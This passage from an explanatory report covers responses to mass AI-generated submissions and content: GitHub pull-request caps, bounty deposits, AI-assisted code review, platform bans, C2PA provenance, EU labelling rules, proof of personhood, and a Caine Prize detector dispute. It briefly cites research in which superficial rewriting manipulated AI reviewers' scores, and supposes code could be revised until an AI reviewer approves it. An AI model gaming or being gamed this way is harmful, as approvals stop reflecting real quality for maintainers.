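Both accounts can be true, because the average wait can be short even if some submissions take much longer. If 5 percent of submissions took two weeks and the rest took about 20 hours, the average would still be 1.5 days, and almost 19,000 submissions a week would face the longer wait. Apple says it gives priority to updates and that some new apps need extra scrutiny. This is consistent with the experience of one studio that had noticed no delay in updates to its established game. A new studio has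 no established game to update, so the delays probably affect it more.

The complaints came from a few anonymous studios, so they don't show how common long waits are. Google Play's better record is also hard to interpret, because it has been adding fewer new apps than the App Store and removes many apps after release, so it may check less beforehand. Faster approval helps developers, but it could leave users to find more of the bad apps.

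### Limits on who can submit and how much

GitHub has given maintainers ways to limit the submissions they receive. In February 2026, it began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who have permission to change the project's code (GitHub, 2026). In June, it began letting projects also restrict issues, the posts in which people report bugs and request features, to collaborators (GitHub, 2026). The terminal program Ghostty accepts pull requests by invitation only, according to heise online's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop*.

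Closing a project to outsiders stops nearly all unwanted pull requests, but it also shuts out newcomers who might have become maintainers. It offers little protection against someone who already has access. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) cites the backdoor in the compression tool xz and the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through software packages. In both cases, the malicious releases came from accounts that were already trusted.

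A milder option is to cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that an agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit, drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. It quotes a maintainer of AutoGPT who says the cap has made the team want to review pull requests again. GitHub's evidence is testimonials, though, and it gives no counts from before and after the cap.

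DataFusion set its cap at three, but Lamb says the number of open pull requests is still climbing. Data from Raskin and colleagues suggest one reason. At least half of the 1,074 authors in their study who had flagged pull requests had only one, so a cap of three would not have stopped them. GitHub also acknowledges that a cap in one project doesn't stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of others.

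The cap still makes contributors choose what matters most to them. DataFusion had clearer success with its testing delays. It cut the wait from hours to minutes by running tests on each contributor's own GitHub allowance of computing time instead of the project's.

GitHub plans to let people bypass the cap if they have an older account or if the project has already accepted one of their pull requests. Reputation is useful evidence, but someone can buy an old account or get a pull request accepted by correcting a spelling mistake, while an honest person with a new account has to wait.

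#### Deposits and better evidence

A deposit could discourage careless reports without excluding newcomers altogether. Suppose a bounty pays $500, and a spammer's reports cost 10 cents each and succeed one time in 100. The spammer makes an average profit of $4.90 per report. If reporters had to deposit $10 and lost it whenever the project rejected a report, the spammer would instead lose about $5 per report. A careful researcher who is right one time in five would still average about $92 per report.

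The deposit penalises inaccurate reports whether or not AI was used, which is an advantage now that many AI reports are good. But some volunteers couldn't pay, and others might resent risking $10 to help a free project. A wealthy company seeking publicity for its scanner could afford to lose the money.

Projects can instead demand evidence that is easy to check. Stenberg asks for a short human-written explanation, a suggested fix, and a reproducer, which is a small program that triggers the flaw. A maintainer can run the reproducer instead of reading pages of argument, although someone still has to decide whether the result is a security problem. Lamb similarly asked a DataFusion contributor to make a change easier to verify. The first version changed more than 1,200 lines, and the final one changed 191.

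### AI-assisted review

Reviewers can also use AI to check submissions, but faster checking may attract more submissions. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, which comments on a pull request before a person decides whether to accept it. They compared how activity changed in projects after the tool became available in 2025.

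At first, pull requests and the maintainers' workload rose sharply. People later sent fewer pull requests, while bots kept sending more. Reviews of people's pull requests became faster, but bots' pull requests took longer to review and merge. One plausible reason for the early rise is that contributors submitted more because they expected quick feedback, while a person still had to make every final decision.

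Most bots in the study followed fixed rules, such as updating a component when a new version came out. Accounts run by LLM agents made only 1.7 percent of the pull requests, so the results may not apply to today's coding agents. Projects that chose the tool may also have expected more work.

Automatic approval has its own risks. Lamb increasingly sees maintainers approve code seemingly because an agent did, which lowers the code's quality. Xu and colleagues cite research in which superficial AI rewriting of academic papers could manipulate AI reviewers' scores. A contributor could likewise revise code until an AI reviewer approves it, without making it more useful.

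AI probably helps most when senders check its findings before submitting them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Maintainers received an average of 16 or 17 reports per project instead of hundreds or more. A volunteer running a scanner at home is less likely to have the time or money to check findings this way.

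### Bans and the loss of payment

Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to listeners, banned music made wholly or substantially with AI in January 2026. It asks users to report suspected tracks and reserves the right to remove them on suspicion alone. The ban may deter people who would label their work honestly, but others can upload AI music without disclosing it. A musician who makes synthetic-sounding music without AI could lose sales if someone mistakenly reports it.

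Deezer tags AI tracks and doesn't recommend them. This is less harsh, since a wrongly tagged track remains available, but its musician can still lose most of their audience. Neither approach is likely to catch every AI track, because the maker can edit the audio or record real instruments over it.

In July 2025, YouTube clarified that channels can't earn money through its partner programme from mass-produced or repetitive videos, whether people or AI made them. It usually leaves the videos online. The rule removes a financial incentive to post them without requiring YouTube to prove that AI was involved. But a human creator who uses the same format every week might also look repetitive. Spammers can still earn money by promoting products, and people who post propaganda don't need YouTube's payments.

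### Labels and provenance records

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is the main technical standard for recording where a file came from. A camera or program that supports C2PA attaches a digitally signed record to each image it creates, stating what made the image. Editing programs can add further signed entries. Software can check the signatures to detect whether anyone has altered the image or the record since they were signed.

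These records are better at supporting honest claims than at exposing dishonest ones. A newspaper can use one to show that a photograph came from a particular camera. But a screenshot doesn't carry the original record, and many older cameras never create one, so a missing record doesn't prove that an image is fake. A valid signature doesn't prove that a scene is real either, since someone could photograph an AI image on a screen.

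An invisible watermark is a pattern hidden in an image, a sound or the choice of words, and it can survive a screenshot or simple copying. It works only if the model's provider adds it, so people can avoid it by running a model without one. They can also rewrite watermarked text until the pattern disappears.

Labels can mislead even when the record behind them is accurate. In 2024, Meta put "Made with AI" labels on real photographs whose owners had made small edits with AI tools. Photographers complained, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which avoids the false claim but is less informative. The experiments with headlines and news articles found that labels can also reduce trust in accurate work.

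#### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains the main labelling duties, which began to apply on August 2, 2026:

- Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
- Companies that provide generators of text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it, as far as this is technically feasible.
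- Organisations that publish deepfakes, realistic but artificial images, audio or video, must disclose that they are artificial. Artistic and satirical works have lighter requirements.
- Organisations that publish AI text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The 2026 amendment gave companies with generators already on the market until December 2 to add the machine-readable marks. All four duties now apply, but it is too soon to measure their effects.

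The rules don't require a visible label on all AI text. The duty to label covers text on matters of public interest, so it probably wouldn't apply to a site with 10,000 AI-written recipes, and a newspaper can avoid it by reviewing its articles. The hidden marks could help search engines identify the recipes, but only if the marks survive and the search engines check for them.

### Proof that a user is human

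Caps and bans are easy to evade when one person can open many accounts. If each account is limited to three open pull requests, someone with 100 accounts can have 300 open at once. Proof of personhood would show that each account belongs to a different person, so the limit would apply to each person.

A site can check passports or other identity documents, but then it or its contractor learns who each user is. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, uses a device that photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code. If nobody has registered a matching code, the person receives a digital credential. A website can then use cryptography to confirm that the user holds a valid credential without learning the user's name.

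The cryptography can protect people from the website, but they still have to trust the company that scans their eyes, and they can't replace an iris the way they can replace a stolen password. Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting this data there in March 2024. A leak of identity documents could expose people who post anonymously about illness, abuse or their government. Anyone without accepted documents or access to a scanner would be shut out.

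Such checks could help a small site with a serious bot problem, as Digg had. They would make it more expensive to run thousands of accounts, but people could rent out their credentials or let an AI agent use their account. They also can't show who wrote a post. Real people may already be posting most of the AI-written posts on LinkedIn, so verifying every user there might barely reduce the share of text written by AI.

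### What a detector flag did to one writer

Simbarashe Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won the Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026 for his story "The Blue Fighter". Days later, The Atlantic published an article suggesting that AI had written it. Pangram's detector had flagged the whole story except an excerpt from another author's poem, according to *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026). Kundizeza denied using AI and said he had drawn on his own family's life.

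In a month-long investigation, the prize's organisers interviewed the people involved and examined Kundizeza's drafts and when he had saved them. They found he had worked on the story for 27 hours. They let the award stand, as NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reported on December 5. Kundizeza told NPR he was relieved, but some people still believe the detector.

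The Atlantic defended its article by saying that Pangram had classed the stories of all 25 previous winners as human. Those winners were also writing for an African prize, so the result is evidence against the idea that the detector simply mistakes African writers' English for AI. Most studies of Pangram have also found no false positives on non-native English, according to NPR.

Even a very accurate detector will eventually flag someone's own writing as AI-generated if enough people use it. Suppose journalists and readers check 2,000 published stories, 20 of them written by AI. A detector that catches all 20 but wrongly flags one human story in 1,000 will flag about 22 stories, two of them written by people, so roughly one accusation in 11 would be false. Real error rates also vary with the kind of text, as Visokay and colleagues found for web pages.

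Unlike a detector's average accuracy, drafts provide evidence about a particular story. They aren't conclusive, since a determined cheat could spend 27 hours retyping and altering a chatbot's text, but they are a better basis for a decision about someone's career than a score alone. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, also warns against accusing a writer based on a detector alone.

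The choice of whom to check can also introduce bias. NPR notes that all the authors accused in this year's prize scandals were nonwhite, and the Caine Prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, called their treatment racism. If people mostly check Black writers' work, those writers will face most of the false accusations even if the detector makes mistakes equally often with everyone. Checking every winner of comparable prizes would show whether that is happening.

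In the other disputes, the Commonwealth Foundation concluded that the allegations against its prizewinner, Jamir Nazir, were unfounded, and the organisers of France's Prix Goncourt dropped Thélyson Orélien's novel from their longlist after investigating him. Orélien also denied using AI.

The Caine Prize has since changed its rules. For the 2027 award, publishers must make a declaration about AI use for every story, and organisers need the writer's consent before running it through a detector, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026). AI-generated text is ineligible even if a person has rewritten it, though writers can still use spelling and grammar tools. The consent rule gives writers some control over the organisers' checks, but journalists can still run published stories through a detector.
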